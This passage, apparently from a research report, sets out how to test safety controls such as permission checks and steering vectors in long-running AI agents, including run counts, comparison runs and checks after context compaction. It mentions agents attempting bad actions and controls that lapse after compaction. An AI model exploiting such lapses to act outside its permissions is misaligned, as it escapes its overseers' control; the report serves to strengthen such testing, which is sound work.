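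A decoding constraint or permission check can still support a narrow safety claim. For example, a safety argument can rely on an agent not sending email if the agent has no tool that can send it, no command line and no network access. The argument has to cover everything the agent can reach. Broader claims, such as that the agent will not harm the company, would require a full list of forbidden calls, which no one can write.

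### What a convincing test would include

Before relying on a control in an unattended agent, a developer would need to test it on runs as long as those in deployment. OpenAI likewise concludes from its incidents that evaluations should match the kinds and lengths of runs that occur in real use. A run counts as failed if the control fails at least once. The table gives the number of independent runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the share of failed runs is below a chosen limit.

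| Limit on failed runs | Runs needed if none fail | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The report on such a test should state how many runs, failures and chances to fail there were. If an agent never had a reason to delete a file, the test has not shown that it would ask before deleting one. Testers can place these chances to fail throughout the run, including just before and after each compaction, and vary them so that the agent does not just repeat an earlier answer.

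Every run with a safeguard needs a comparison run without it at the same steps. OpenAI notes that a replayed model does not always attempt the same bad action again, partly because of randomness. So a model that behaves well with a safeguard on might have behaved well without it. Replaying the same cases without the safeguard would show how often the action recurs. Forking transcripts late in a run, as described earlier, gives many such comparisons with little compute. But 300 continuations of three transcripts are not 300 independent runs, because all the continuations of one transcript share everything that happened before the fork.

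A steering vector should be tested at several strengths in the agent itself. Pinto required at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the half-effect strength within that range in both chat and agent tests. Only one of the 25 pairs of chat and agent tests in his earlier data met that standard.

The analysis also excluded cases in which the half-effect strength was so high that the vector's effect could no longer be told apart from that of random vectors. In one of these cases, a refusal vector on OLMo-2-7B worked almost perfectly in the agent at a strength of 30, but at 43 the output became incoherent and the measured effect fell to about zero. The fitted curve treated this collapse as part of the normal response and implied that the agent needed about 20 more units of strength than chat, while the raw measurements pointed to about 4 fewer. Testers therefore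 have to score coherence at every strength and check the individual results as well as the fitted curve.

Testers have to use the deployed software, with its own rules for compaction and KV cache reuse, because a result from an agent that re-encodes its transcript at every step may not apply to one that reuses steered keys and values. The run should be long enough to include several compactions, and testers should check after each one whether the rule is still in the context and the vector is still active. They should also repeat the tests for refusals, honesty and treatment of users early and late in the run, with the control on at its chosen strength.

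A test of 300 runs is practical when the runs are of moderate length. At 10 seconds per step, 300 runs of 1,000 steps take about 830 hours of agent time, and a developer can do many of them in parallel. If each run lasts two weeks, the total is more than 11 years. A developer who cannot test at that length could limit each run to a length they have tested, then start a new one with a fresh context, the full system prompt and a human check of the work so far.
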